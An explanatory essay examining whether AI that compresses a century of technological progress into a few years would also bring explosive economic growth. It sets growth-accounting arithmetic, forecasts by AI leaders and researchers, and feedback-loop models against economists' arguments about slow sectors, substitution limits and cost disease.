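# Can a century of technological progress in a few years bring equally fast economic growth? The limits set by infrastructure, capital and labour

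## The claim and the arithmetic of growth

Economic growth is the yearly increase in the goods and services an economy produces. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900 and so doubles every 20 to 30 years, as Tom Davidson wrote in a 2021 summary for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Some AI company leaders and researchers expect advanced AI to bring compressed progress, meaning a century of scientific and technical advances within about five to ten years. Many of them infer that the economy would grow correspondingly faster. The extreme case is called explosive growth, which usually means growth of world output above 30 per cent a year.

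Technological progress and economic growth are different things. A scientific advance is a piece of knowledge, which can spread at almost no cost. A richer economy also contains more power stations, sewers, houses and machines, which somebody has to pay for and build.

The best-known forecast of compressed progress is about biology and medicine, though it is often taken to be broader. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted 50 to 100 years of progress in those fields over 5 to 10 years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) made the broader claim that AI able to replace human researchers would probably deliver a century of technological progress in a decade. They treated rapid industrial expansion as a separate development that would also need capable robots.

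Davidson's summary defines technological progress and economic growth together, which leaves no gap between them. In it, ten years of 30 per cent growth would contain as much "technological and economic progress" as the last hundred years. That includes putting inventions to use, so the electrification of Britain and the United States, which ran from 1880 to 1950, would take seven years. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy similarly equates ten years of 20 per cent annual growth with about 90 years of technological progress at the usual 2 per cent. The conversion works only if growth and technological progress are the same thing, or at least move together.

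AI already does high-level research. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) doubt that double-digit growth is near, but in September they wrote in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that the explosion in AI capabilities is "already happening". They linked to an OpenAI announcement of a solution concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A mathematical result is good evidence of ability, but it doesn't measure how much faster research as a whole has become.

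### Output, capital and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a year. To avoid double counting, statisticians include the loaf that a household buys but not the flour that the baker bought, because the price of the loaf already covers the flour. To measure growth, they also remove inflation, so that a rise in the price of bread does not count as a rise in output. GDP can rise because bakers make more loaves or better ones.

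The baker's oven, shop and delivery van are capital. A country's capital stock is all the buildings, machines, vehicles and infrastructure in use there, and investment is spending on additions and replacements. Some investment only offsets depreciation, the value that capital loses each year through wear and age. A bakery with 100,000 dollars of equipment that wears out at 10 per cent a year must invest 10,000 dollars a year to maintain the value of its equipment. Depreciation rates vary widely between types of capital. *Comparing Labour and Total Factor Productivity Growth and Level* (Cette, Kocoglu and Mairesse, 2009), a study of four rich countries, assumes rates of 2.5 per cent a year for buildings, 10 per cent for ordinary equipment and 30 per cent for computers and software.

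Labour productivity is output per hour of work. A baker who gets a second oven may bake more loaves an hour, and economists credit that gain to capital. If the baker instead finds a better way to run the old oven, and gets more bread from the same equipment and hours, economists credit the gain to total factor productivity (TFP), the output growth that more capital or labour does not explain. The paper behind Bergeaud's (2024) talk *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* illustrates TFP with a chemist whose new formula halves the solvent a drug requires. In the talk, Bergeaud reports that US GDP per person has grown at a steady 2 per cent a year since 1890.

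Besiroglu, following the economist Paul Romer, distinguishes ideas from other inputs. Any number of people can use an equation or a programming language without using it up, while each extra person in a building leaves less room for the rest. Every bakery in the world could adopt a new baking method next month, but someone would have to make a new oven for each one.

### Growth rates and levels

The 2 per cent figure is a sound starting point for the United States. *Revisiting U.S. Productivity Growth over the Past Century* (Gordon, 2010) estimates that output per person grew by 2.17 per cent a year between 1929 and 2007.

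If output per person grows by 2 per cent a year for a century, it multiplies by 1.02^100, or about 7.2. To achieve the same rise in ten years, each year must match ten years of growth at the old rate, so output per person must grow by about 22 per cent a year (1.02^10 ≈ 1.219). To achieve it in five years, each year must match twenty years of growth, or about 49 per cent a year. In either case, an average income of 50,000 dollars would rise to about 362,000 dollars.

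| Rise in output | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2-fold | 100 years | 2% | 35 years |
| 2-fold | 15 years | 4.7% | 15 years |
| 10-fold | 15 years | 16.6% | 4.5 years |
| 7.2-fold | 10 years | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 7.2-fold | 5 years | 49% | 1.75 years |

Because growth compounds, a decade at ten times the usual rate produces slightly less than a century's worth of growth. Ten years at 20 per cent multiply output by 6.2, as much as 92 years at 2 per cent, which is close to Clancy's round figure. For the world economy, which usually grows by 3 per cent a year, a full century's growth in a decade would require 34 per cent a year, a little above the usual threshold for explosive growth.

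Moll and Imas advise people to think about levels before rates, by first deciding how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth this implies. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a great deal, but it takes only 4.7 per cent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 per cent, a rate that would make the country a hundred times as rich in 30 years. They add that growth would not jump overnight, and that a slow start raises the rate needed later. To fit the century's rise into a decade, growth would have to run at about 46 per cent a year in the last five years if it stayed at 2 per cent in the first five.

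### Where a century of growth came from

Growth accounting is the standard method for dividing past growth among its sources. It dates from the work of Robert Solow in the 1950s and rests on a simple formula for output:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Here Y is GDP, K is the capital stock, L is total hours worked and A is TFP. The exponents reflect the division of national income, of which about 30 per cent goes to the owners of capital and 70 per cent to workers. For small changes, GDP growth equals TFP growth plus 0.3 times capital growth plus 0.7 times growth in hours.

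Doubling both capital and hours worked doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 23 per cent, because the same workers must operate twice as many machines. Raising output 7.2-fold through capital alone would take about 735 times as much capital. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it is why they do not expect investment alone to deliver a century of growth while human labour remains necessary.

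The study by Cette and colleagues covers the United States from 1890 to 2006. GDP grew by an average of about 3.5 per cent a year over that period. Capital supplied roughly 1.0 percentage point of that, additional hours of work 0.9 and total factor productivity 1.6. Output per hour rose twelvefold, at 2.2 per cent a year. Output per person rose a little more slowly, partly because Americans took some of the gain as free time. The average working year fell from 2,850 hours to 1,710.

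Their figures also imply that the American capital stock, which includes buildings and machines, grew at close to 3.5 per cent a year, about the same pace as GDP. The capital-output ratio, the value of the capital stock divided by a year's output, therefore hardly moved.

Output per person is a better basis for comparison than total GDP because total hours worked also grew over the century. At 3.5 per cent a year, total GDP grows about 31-fold in a hundred years, and achieving that in a decade would take growth of 41 per cent a year. But much of the rise came from a larger population, which better technology cannot supply in ten years unless machines do the work of the extra people.

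If a century's worth of TFP growth arrived in ten years while capital and hours stayed the same, output per hour would rise 4.9-fold, or 17 per cent a year. If capital per hour also grew as much as it did over the real century, output per hour would rise 8.8-fold, or 24 per cent a year. Without the growth in capital, output per hour would therefore end up almost 50 per cent lower, but it would still grow fast enough to give the optimists a strong case on this calculation.

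This calculation is generous to them, though, because TFP is whatever growth remains after the subtraction, not a measure of science. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2017), in *GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries*, recall an old description of it as "a measure of our ignorance". They estimate that an extra year of schooling for the average adult raises TFP by 4.9 per cent. Average schooling has risen by 9 to 11 years since 1890 in the rich economies they studied, enough to add 44 to 54 percentage points to TFP. Faster research could not give a whole adult population nine more years of school within a decade, although AI might find a substitute. Some of the remaining TFP growth depended on new equipment, so holding capital fixed would have blocked that part.

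The growth rate also depends on which century the forecasters have in mind. The FRED series *Total Factor Productivity at Constant National Prices for United States*, from an international dataset called the Penn World Table, rises from 0.636 in 1954 to 1 in 2021, or about 0.7 per cent a year. That is less than half the average that Cette and colleagues found for their longer period, though the methods differ as well as the dates. At 0.7 per cent a year, TFP would only double in a century. Compressing that century into ten years, with capital and hours fixed, gives growth of about 7 per cent a year instead of 17. This would still be extraordinary for a rich country, but far short of explosive growth.

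None of these splits is precise. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2018), in *Long-Term Growth and Productivity Trends*, call the division between capital and TFP statistically fragile because it depends on fixed income shares, guesses about how long equipment lasts and price indices that miss improvements in quality. Estimates of total growth also vary. They put US growth in 1890–1913 at 3.6 per cent a year, compared with 4.1 in the 2009 study. Despite these uncertainties, they found that TFP contributed more than the growth of capital per hour in all the economies they examined.

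### Knowledge, physical output and measured GDP

Arguments about compressed progress often treat growth in knowledge, physical output and measured GDP as the same thing, but their rates can differ widely.

Knowledge can advance faster in some fields than in others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest acceleration in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and less where researchers need slow or expensive experiments. They measure progress as an average across fields, so a century's worth could arrive in a decade even with no advance in medicine or particle physics. By the same logic, it could arrive with no advance in how people lay pipes or pour concrete. Amodei forecasts a century of progress in ten years and doubts it could happen in one, because experiments on cells and animals take time and must often be done in sequence.

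Physical output, such as tonnes of steel, kilowatt-hours and finished houses, has lagged knowledge by decades. Inventors had a working dynamo by 1868, but Bergeaud and colleagues, citing the historian Paul David, note that industry took another 50 to 60 years to exploit it fully. The lag also varied by country. *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2014) finds that the wave of productivity growth from electricity, engines and chemicals reached the United States between the wars and the other advanced economies only after 1945. Engineers in Europe and Japan had the knowledge before then, and wars, institutions and the pace of adoption explain much of the delay. This history suggests that the state of science alone is a poor guide to output, though it does not establish how long the next lag will be.

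Measured GDP differs again, because statisticians weight each product by its price. Take an economy where households spend a tenth of their money on software and the rest on everything else. Over a decade AI makes software ten times cheaper, people use ten times as much of it, and nothing else changes. At the old prices, output has risen by 90 per cent. At the new prices, it has risen by about 10 per cent. US statisticians use a chained index, which keeps updating the prices, and with that method the rise is about 26 per cent, or 2.3 per cent a year. All three figures describe the same economy, which has no more houses than before. The choice of method also affects estimates of past growth. Gordon notes that the American switch to chained indices in 1999 led to a large upward revision of growth between 1929 and 1948.

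GDP can also miss gains that people value. A cheap pill that ended a chronic disease might reduce measured spending on treatment while greatly improving patients' lives. GDP also excludes unpaid work at home and extra leisure. A century of medical progress could therefore happen in a decade and add little to measured GDP. But mismeasurement explains at most a sixth of the fall in productivity growth between 1996–2005 and 2005–2013, according to an estimate that Bergeaud and colleagues cite.

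## The case that compressed progress brings explosive growth

People who expect explosive growth argue that AI would give the economy better methods by speeding up research, and more workers by building machines that do human work. The best-known forecasts start with faster research, but the growth theory behind the highest growth estimates depends mainly on replacing workers.

### Amodei's forecasts

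In his 2024 essay, Amodei assumes an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Such a system would bring rapid progress in biology and medicine, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

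He starts from the history of biology, where he reckons that about one major discovery a year, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of the progress. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and some discoveries come decades late. CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, had been known since the 1980s, but biologists took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. If a shortage of talent was limiting discovery, millions of talented AI researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. The examples fit his view, but he chose them from the successes, so they don't show how many equally clever ideas failed in the laboratory.

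He expects things other than intelligence to limit what very capable AI can do, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. He lists five limits. Experiments take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists can't choose between theories without more results from accelerators. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws and habits slow change, and physics makes some things impossible. He expects AI to get around many of these limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires live animals.

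He is more tentative about economic growth. He gives a figure only for the developing world, where a "dream scenario" would be growth of 20 per cent a year. Half would come from better economic decisions. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late twentieth century, and he suggests AI advisers could match or beat the human planners behind that success. The other half would come from the spread of new technology, including medicine, energy and building materials. He thinks such growth would raise income per person in sub-Saharan Africa to China's current level within 5 to 10 years.

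He is less confident, however, that AI can speed up growth than that it can invent technologies, because economies are more complex and face more human constraints. Corruption and weak institutions are obstacles, and he doubts that governments will or should hand economic policy over to AI. He describes the scenario as a goal to work towards, "not what happens by default".

By 2026 Amodei no longer applied the figure only to poor countries. In January he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that his earlier essay had suggested sustained growth of 10–20 per cent a year may be possible; he did not mention the developing world. The next month he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same range for the economy in general and ruled out 300 per cent. He said the industry's computing power was tripling every year but the economy could not grow that fast, so growth in computing power would eventually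 have to slow to the economy's pace. Moll and Imas cite a *New York Times* piece from the same month in which he put the figure at 10–15 per cent.

Part of the 2024 reasoning doesn't apply to rich countries. The East Asian economies achieved catch-up growth, in which a poorer country grows fast by adopting technology already in use elsewhere. The United States has few countries to copy from. Amodei also told Patel that he expects markets to spread the benefits of AI within rich countries, and that he worries more about people in the developing world missing out.

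### Higher forecasts

In October 2026 Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said the company's internal modelling projects that US GDP will rise from 30 trillion dollars to 44 trillion by 2030, according to The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026). That is about 10 per cent a year over four years, or less in real terms if the figures include inflation. Clark said the number sounds "very outlandish". Moll and Imas point out that Anthropic's published economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

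Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his essay *Situational Awareness*. Moll and Imas quote his statement that the decade ahead "could see economic growth rates of 30%/year and beyond". They also quote Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, who advises people to plan for "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 per cent a year. Douglas may have meant several doublings over the decade, and three would require growth of only 23 per cent a year.

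| Forecast | Growth per year | Output after ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clark, United States | 10% | 2.6 times |
| Amodei in 2026, economy in general | 10–20% | 2.6 to 6.2 times |
| Amodei in 2024, developing world | 20% | 6.2 times |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% | 13.8 times |
| Douglas, as Moll and Imas read him | 100% | 1,024 times |

Amodei's range falls short of explosive growth, although no economy at the technological frontier has sustained even 10 per cent annual growth for a decade. The people who hold these views build AI or have built it, so they know the technology well, but growth also depends on how the rest of the economy responds.

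### How research could speed up

MacAskill and Moorhouse base their forecast of a century of progress in a decade on the growth of research effort. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the amount of thinking AI systems can do grows more than 500 times as fast. This adds little to the combined research effort while AI does only a small part of the research, but once AI's share is larger, the combined effort rises quickly.

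Suppose that human researchers do 100 units of work a year and AI does 1, and that human work grows by 4 per cent a year while AI work grows tenfold. The total rises from 101 units to 114 after one year, 208 after two and about 1,110 after three. Technology would advance more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the increase in effort would be large enough to outweigh this.

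Their argument supports compressed progress, at least in fields where thinking is the scarce input. Showing that this progress would bring explosive GDP growth requires a further argument.

### Why machine workers change the arithmetic

That step begins with the growth-accounting formula, with A read as technology:

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

If a country doubles its bakeries (K) and its bakers (L), its output of bread (Y) doubles too. It doesn't need new recipes to do this, because the new bakeries can use the old ones. If it also finds recipes and methods that are twice as good, A doubles as well and output quadruples. Doubling every input therefore more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

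Increasing returns make growth accelerate only if extra output leads to more of the inputs. A richer economy can buy more capital and pay for more research, but it can't buy more people.

For most of history, more output meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. Davidson argued in *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* (2021) that this loop helps explain why world growth sped up over the past 10,000 years. In the late nineteenth century, families in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as incomes rose, so higher output no longer led to more people. Output still fed back into capital and technology, but those two alone did not have increasing returns. That fits the steady growth of income per person in the leading economies since then.

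AI could restore the feedback loop, because companies can use their revenue to build more machine workers. Davidson judged explosive growth by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The long history of economic growth fits his theory, but estimates of output thousands of years ago are based on little evidence, and other explanations may fit them too.

The condition for accelerating growth becomes clearer if X stands for everything that output can buy:

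Y = A × X^b

Today X includes only capital, and b is 0.3. If machines could do all human work, X would also include the workforce, and b would be 1. A company could then double its output by copying an entire factory, staff included.

Research adds to this. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1 per cent. If the economy always invests the same share of its income, 1 per cent more output leads to 1 per cent more X and r per cent better technology. Together these raise output by a further b + r per cent. Growth accelerates if

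b + r > 1

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, use a value of 0.32 for r, which reflects how much harder new ideas have become to find. If b is 0.3, b + r is 0.62. An extra 1 per cent of output then produces a further 0.62 per cent, then 0.38, then 0.24, and the effect dies away. Even this overstates the effect in today's economy, because research also needs human researchers. If b is 1, the sum is 1.32, and the same 1 per cent leads to 1.32, then 1.74, then 2.30. Growth would accelerate at any b above 0.68, so the argument holds even if scarce land or materials stop companies from copying factories perfectly. Erdil and Besiroglu call the argument relatively strong because standard models of research and growth so consistently predict this acceleration.

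World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a looser version in money terms, in which each dollar the economy spends on running AI must eventually return more than a dollar of output.

A worked example shows how much the condition matters. Three economies each start with output of 100 and capital of 300, and invest 30 per cent of output. For simplicity, the example assumes that capital doesn't wear out and research takes effect at once. The table gives each economy's growth rate at different levels of output.

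| Output | Human workers, fixed technology | Machine workers, fixed technology | Machine workers, improving technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 10% | 18% |
| 400 | 0.1% | 10% | 23% |
| 800 | 0.02% | 10% | 29% |

With human workers, diminishing returns make growth fade. When machines do the work, new capital also adds workers, so growth holds steady at 10 per cent. If technology also improves, each machine produces more than the last, which leaves more output to invest. Output then doubles in 4.2 years, and the next three doublings take 3.4, 2.7 and 2.2 years.

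In the formula, these doubling times shrink towards zero and output becomes infinite after about 21 years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and the date on which it reaches infinity a singularity. No real economy could follow the curve that far, because the nineteenth doubling would take less than a month, too little time to build most of what the economy would have to contain.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related point about AI that improves AI, focusing on the generation time, or how long it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He shows that a singularity is harder to reach than recent models inspired by economics suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching one. This weakens the most dramatic version of the theory but not the forecast of very fast growth. In the example, growth approaches 30 per cent after only three doublings, which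 take about ten years.

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that explosive growth doesn't require increasing returns. If companies can build machine workers, the workforce grows as fast as investment allows, as in the table's middle column. But the rate depends on what the machines cost. With a capital-output ratio of 3, an economy like this would have to invest 90 per cent of its output to grow by 30 per cent a year. To grow that fast at normal rates of investment, it would need machine workers that cost much less relative to what they produce.

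### Growth from automating part of the economy

Erdil and Besiroglu also argue that output could jump to a much higher level if AI took over a large share of all tasks within a few years, and that growth would be very fast during the jump.

Suppose AI takes over 30 per cent of tasks and all the remaining tasks are essential to the economy. The people who did the automated tasks move to the other 70 per cent, which then have 43 per cent more workers. If capital keeps up, output can rise by as much as 43 per cent. That is growth of 20 per cent a year if the rise takes two years, but only 3.6 per cent a year if it takes ten.

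The research group Epoch AI built a much more detailed model of such a transition. *GATE* (2025) links three modules, which cover AI development, the automation of tasks and the wider economy. Investment buys computing power, and better algorithms make it more effective. Together they determine which tasks AI can do. Automating those tasks raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more AI. The model also limits how fast the capital stock can adjust. It is meant for exploring possible paths, and the growth it produces depends on the assumptions users choose about technology and frictions.

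Double-digit growth could come before AI can do everything, but it would then depend on how quickly tasks are automated. In the simple formula, automating 30 per cent of labour raises b only to 0.51, which is too low for growth to feed on itself, so rapid automation would have to supply much of the early growth. Automation could be slowed because many tasks involve physical work and would have to wait for robots, and because firms may take years to start using AI for a task it can already do.

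In his interview with Patel, Amodei gave evidence for both fast and slow adoption of AI. He said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly 100 million dollars in 2023 to more than 9 billion in 2025, and that he expects AI to spread faster than any earlier technology. He also described large companies that adopt Anthropic's products many months after start-ups do, because their lawyers, security teams and managers must approve them first. Anthropic's growth is good evidence that customers want AI, but weaker evidence about how soon they will reorganise their work around it.

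### Feedback between fields of research

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) come closest to deriving explosive growth from research itself. They start from the standard assumption that ideas become harder to find, so steady progress takes ever more research. They split research into sectors that help one another. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would speed up work on software. They call this a technological feedback loop. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research.

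Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, automating all software research but only 5 per cent of activity in the other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

If that is right, growth could begin to accelerate before AI replaced most workers. The six-year figure may not be reliable, though, because it comes from a simple simulation that extends recent trends far beyond the conditions that produced them. Ord's point about the time each loop takes also applies here. Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result as long as tasks are automated fast enough, so the outcome still depends on how quickly machines take over work outside software.

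The economic loop can also run within a single AI company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which builds on the work of Davidson and colleagues, points out that "output" in such a model can mean either a country's GDP or one AI company's revenue. A company that sells better models earns more money and collects more data, and can use both to improve the next model. The paper treats this as already happening and notes that it could speed up AI without much effect on GDP, so an explosion in AI capabilities would not prove that explosive economic growth had begun.

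### From more knowledge to machine labour

The case for explosive growth often shifts from AI that makes discoveries to AI that does everyone's work. In the formula, discoveries raise A but not b, which stays at 0.3 as long as people do the work. Research alone would make growth accelerate only if r exceeded 0.7, more than twice the value Erdil and Besiroglu use.

A century of discoveries in ten years could still make people much richer. With capital and working hours fixed, a century's worth of total factor productivity growth would raise output by roughly 7 to 17 per cent a year, depending on which century is used. But that growth would slow when the burst of discoveries ended, instead of reinforcing itself.

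AI researchers replace human labour, but scientists and engineers are a small part of the workforce. To raise b, machines must also do the work of accountants, drivers, nurses and electricians. In the simple formula, b passes 0.68 once machines do the work that now accounts for about 54 per cent of all wages. Automating every job done at a computer would be enough if those jobs account for 60 per cent of wages, but would fall just short if they account for half. The exact threshold is only as accurate as the estimate of r, but the example shows why physical work matters so much.

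The argument has changed across Amodei's essays. In the 2024 essay, he expected people to keep an advantage in the physical world "for a significant time". But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans" and argues that physical jobs may offer people only a short reprieve, since AI can speed up the development of robots and then control them. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from 2026, attributes very rapid growth to faster science, better technology and more efficient operations. It adds that AI may become a general substitute for human "cognitive abilities", which does not include the manual work that most construction requires.

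His view of robots may be correct, but it is a separate forecast, and progress in biology or mathematics is not evidence for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the two forecasts separately. Whether robots and factories could multiply quickly is mostly a question about industry.

The research institute RAND simulated economic growth in a "Tool World", in which AI only assists workers, and an "Agent World", in which it can replace them completely. Across many simulations with varying assumptions, GDP grew faster in Agent World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year and a median of 2.6. RAND describes its results as an upper bound on the economic gains, because it assumes that developers make such AI safe and that companies deploy it successfully. A gain of that size would more than double a rich country's usual growth rate, but it is far from explosive growth.

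The threshold of 54 per cent also rests on the favourable assumption that plentiful machine work can make up for scarce human work. Output can then keep rising even if people still do almost half of all jobs. If the economy instead needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, the remaining human work limits how fast output can grow, however much machines do elsewhere.

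## The case that slow sectors hold growth down

Many economists who doubt that explosive growth is near accept that AI is improving very quickly, but they doubt that the rest of the economy will keep up. People need houses, meals, electricity and medical care as well as software, and progress in one of these does little to relieve a shortage of another. A necessary part of production that improves slowly limits total output, so economists call it a weak link.

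Moll and Imas concede that "absolutely nothing" in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that an ordinary textbook model produces explosive growth once machines replace workers. But they doubt that the real economy will meet the conditions these models assume. They consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline, though they stress the uncertainty and don't call it a forecast.

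### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas list five assumptions that they think must all hold:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, and not on things that still need human work or scarce materials.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber attacks don't destroy much economic value.
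5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

A long list of requirements can make almost any outcome look unlikely. If each of the five requirements had an independent 70 per cent chance of holding, all five would hold only 17 per cent of the time. But they aren't independent, because AI that could quickly automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. Explosive technological progress may not be necessary, since an economy of machine workers could grow by 10 per cent a year through investment alone. The sceptics' case depends mainly on how fast automation spreads and what people buy afterwards.

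Moll has bet money on his view, on terms agreed in August and set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill, who co-wrote the forecast of a century of technological progress in a decade, staked 10,000 dollars against Moll's 40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen joined MacAskill's side with 25,000 dollars each, against 200,000 from Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15 per cent above its highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

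At odds of 4 to 1, the bet is fair to someone who thinks the chance is 20 per cent, so MacAskill need not believe that such growth is likely. A win for Moll would not settle the wider argument, because output per person could grow by 12 per cent every year until 2033 without reaching the threshold.

### How weak links limit output

Imagine an economy in which fast-improving sectors account for 80 per cent of spending and slow ones for the other 20 per cent. How much the slow sectors matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one product can replace another. Above 1, people readily switch to whatever has become cheap. Below 1, they mostly need both. With an elasticity of 0.5, total output is the weighted harmonic mean of the two groups:

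Y = 1 / (0.8/F + 0.2/S)

F and S are the outputs of the fast and slow sectors. Both start at 1, so Y does too. If the fast sectors become ten times as productive and the slow ones don't improve, Y rises to 1 / (0.08 + 0.2), or about 3.6. If the fast sectors become infinitely productive, the first term disappears and Y rises to 1 / 0.2, or 5. Unlimited output from four fifths of the economy would make people only five times as rich, because they would have no more of what the slow sectors produce.

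A fivefold rise within ten years would still mean growth of 17 per cent a year. Weak links of this size would allow double-digit growth for a decade but would prevent it from continuing after that.

The limit is tighter if products are harder to replace. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use an elasticity of 0.3 in their main calculations. They derive a general formula for the most that output can rise when tasks with a share s of GDP become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, where σ is the elasticity:

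Largest rise = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 per cent if the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, and by less if it were 0.3. Cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, by one rough estimate. Making all of it infinitely productive would raise GDP by 50 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by less than 20 per cent at 0.3.

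These calculations leave out the fact that people whose work AI takes over can move to the slow sectors. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu argued that concentrating workers on the remaining tasks, together with a huge supply of digital workers, could multiply output by 10 to 100 even if AI could only ever do three quarters of all tasks. The table shows how much difference moving workers makes in the 80/20 economy. It gives the maximum rise in output if the fast sectors became infinitely productive, assuming that labour is the only input and that workers can change jobs freely.

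| Elasticity of substitution | Workers stay where they are | Workers move to the slow sectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5-fold | 7.5-fold |
| 0.3 | 2-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| 0.75 | 125-fold | 625-fold |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling rises from fivefold to 25-fold, because the slow sectors end up with five times as many workers. Besiroglu's estimate is therefore reasonable on these assumptions. A 25-fold rise means growth of 38 per cent a year if it takes ten years, but under 7 per cent if it takes fifty.

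The assumptions favour the optimists, however. An accountant can't become an electrician in a week, and the new electricians would need vans, tools and buildings to work on. AI may also reach much less than 80 per cent of the economy at first. Suppose that cognitive workers, other workers and the owners of capital each receive a third of GDP, and that cognitive work becomes free and unlimited. If all the displaced people take up other work, they double the labour available for it. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no extra capital, output then doubles:

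Y = 1 / ((1/3)/2 + (1/3)/1) = 2

If output doubled over 15 years, it would grow by 4.7 per cent a year, within the range that Moll and Imas suggest. If the capital stock also doubled, output would triple, growing by 7.6 per cent a year. Growth well above that would require machines to do much of the physical work too.

### Why spending moves to what stays scarce

When output of something rises tenfold, people rarely want ten times as much of it at the old price. In the 80/20 example where workers stay in their sectors, the price of the fast sectors' products falls by a larger factor than their quantity rises. The fast sectors' share of spending therefore drops from 80 per cent to 29 per cent, and the slow sectors' share rises to 71 per cent.

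Wages also push spending toward slow sectors. Employers in these sectors compete for staff with employers whose workers produce more every year, so they have to raise pay and prices even when the work has barely changed. Economists call this cost disease and associate it with William Baumol's work in the 1960s. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond compares the pay of baristas in Washington, about 17 dollars an hour, with an average wage in India of 2 or 3 dollars. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in Washington still earn more because their customers are richer and other employers there pay more.

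Farming shows how far the shift can go. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, notes that in 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single combine. Food became so cheap that agriculture, once about half of US GDP, is now only a couple of per cent, so another tenfold gain in farm productivity would hardly affect GDP.

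Computing is a similar case. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), estimates that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet US growth stayed close to 2 per cent. Jones's slides for a talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), show that information technology's share of the economy has stayed in the low single digits since 1985, because prices fell about as fast as use grew.

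Measured GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so further productivity gains in making a product count for less as its share shrinks. In the table, productivity rises by 30 per cent a year in the fast sectors of the 80/20 economy and doesn't change in the slow sectors. The elasticity is again 0.5.

| Years since start | Productivity of fast sectors | GDP growth if workers stay | GDP growth if workers move |
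|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 23% | 23% |
| 9 | 10 | 7% | 15% |
| 18 | 100 | 0.9% | 7% |

In this example, GDP growth falls below 1 per cent within two decades if workers don't change sectors, even though technological progress in the fast sectors never slows. Part of the slowdown is real, since people who already have a hundred times as much of something gain little from having more. But the slowdown also means that GDP can be a poor guide to technology. The economist Trammell (2025) argues that GDP has "no necessary connection" to what people intuitively mean by technological capacity, although he doesn't consider this a very strong reason to expect slow GDP growth after full automation.

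The table supports the sceptics less than it seems to, because output would still rise almost 13-fold in 18 years with workers moving, an average of about 15 per cent a year. A sceptic who expects single-digit growth throughout must believe that the fast sectors will be smaller or improve more slowly than the table assumes. Construction, where productivity has long stagnated, is an obvious candidate for the slow group.

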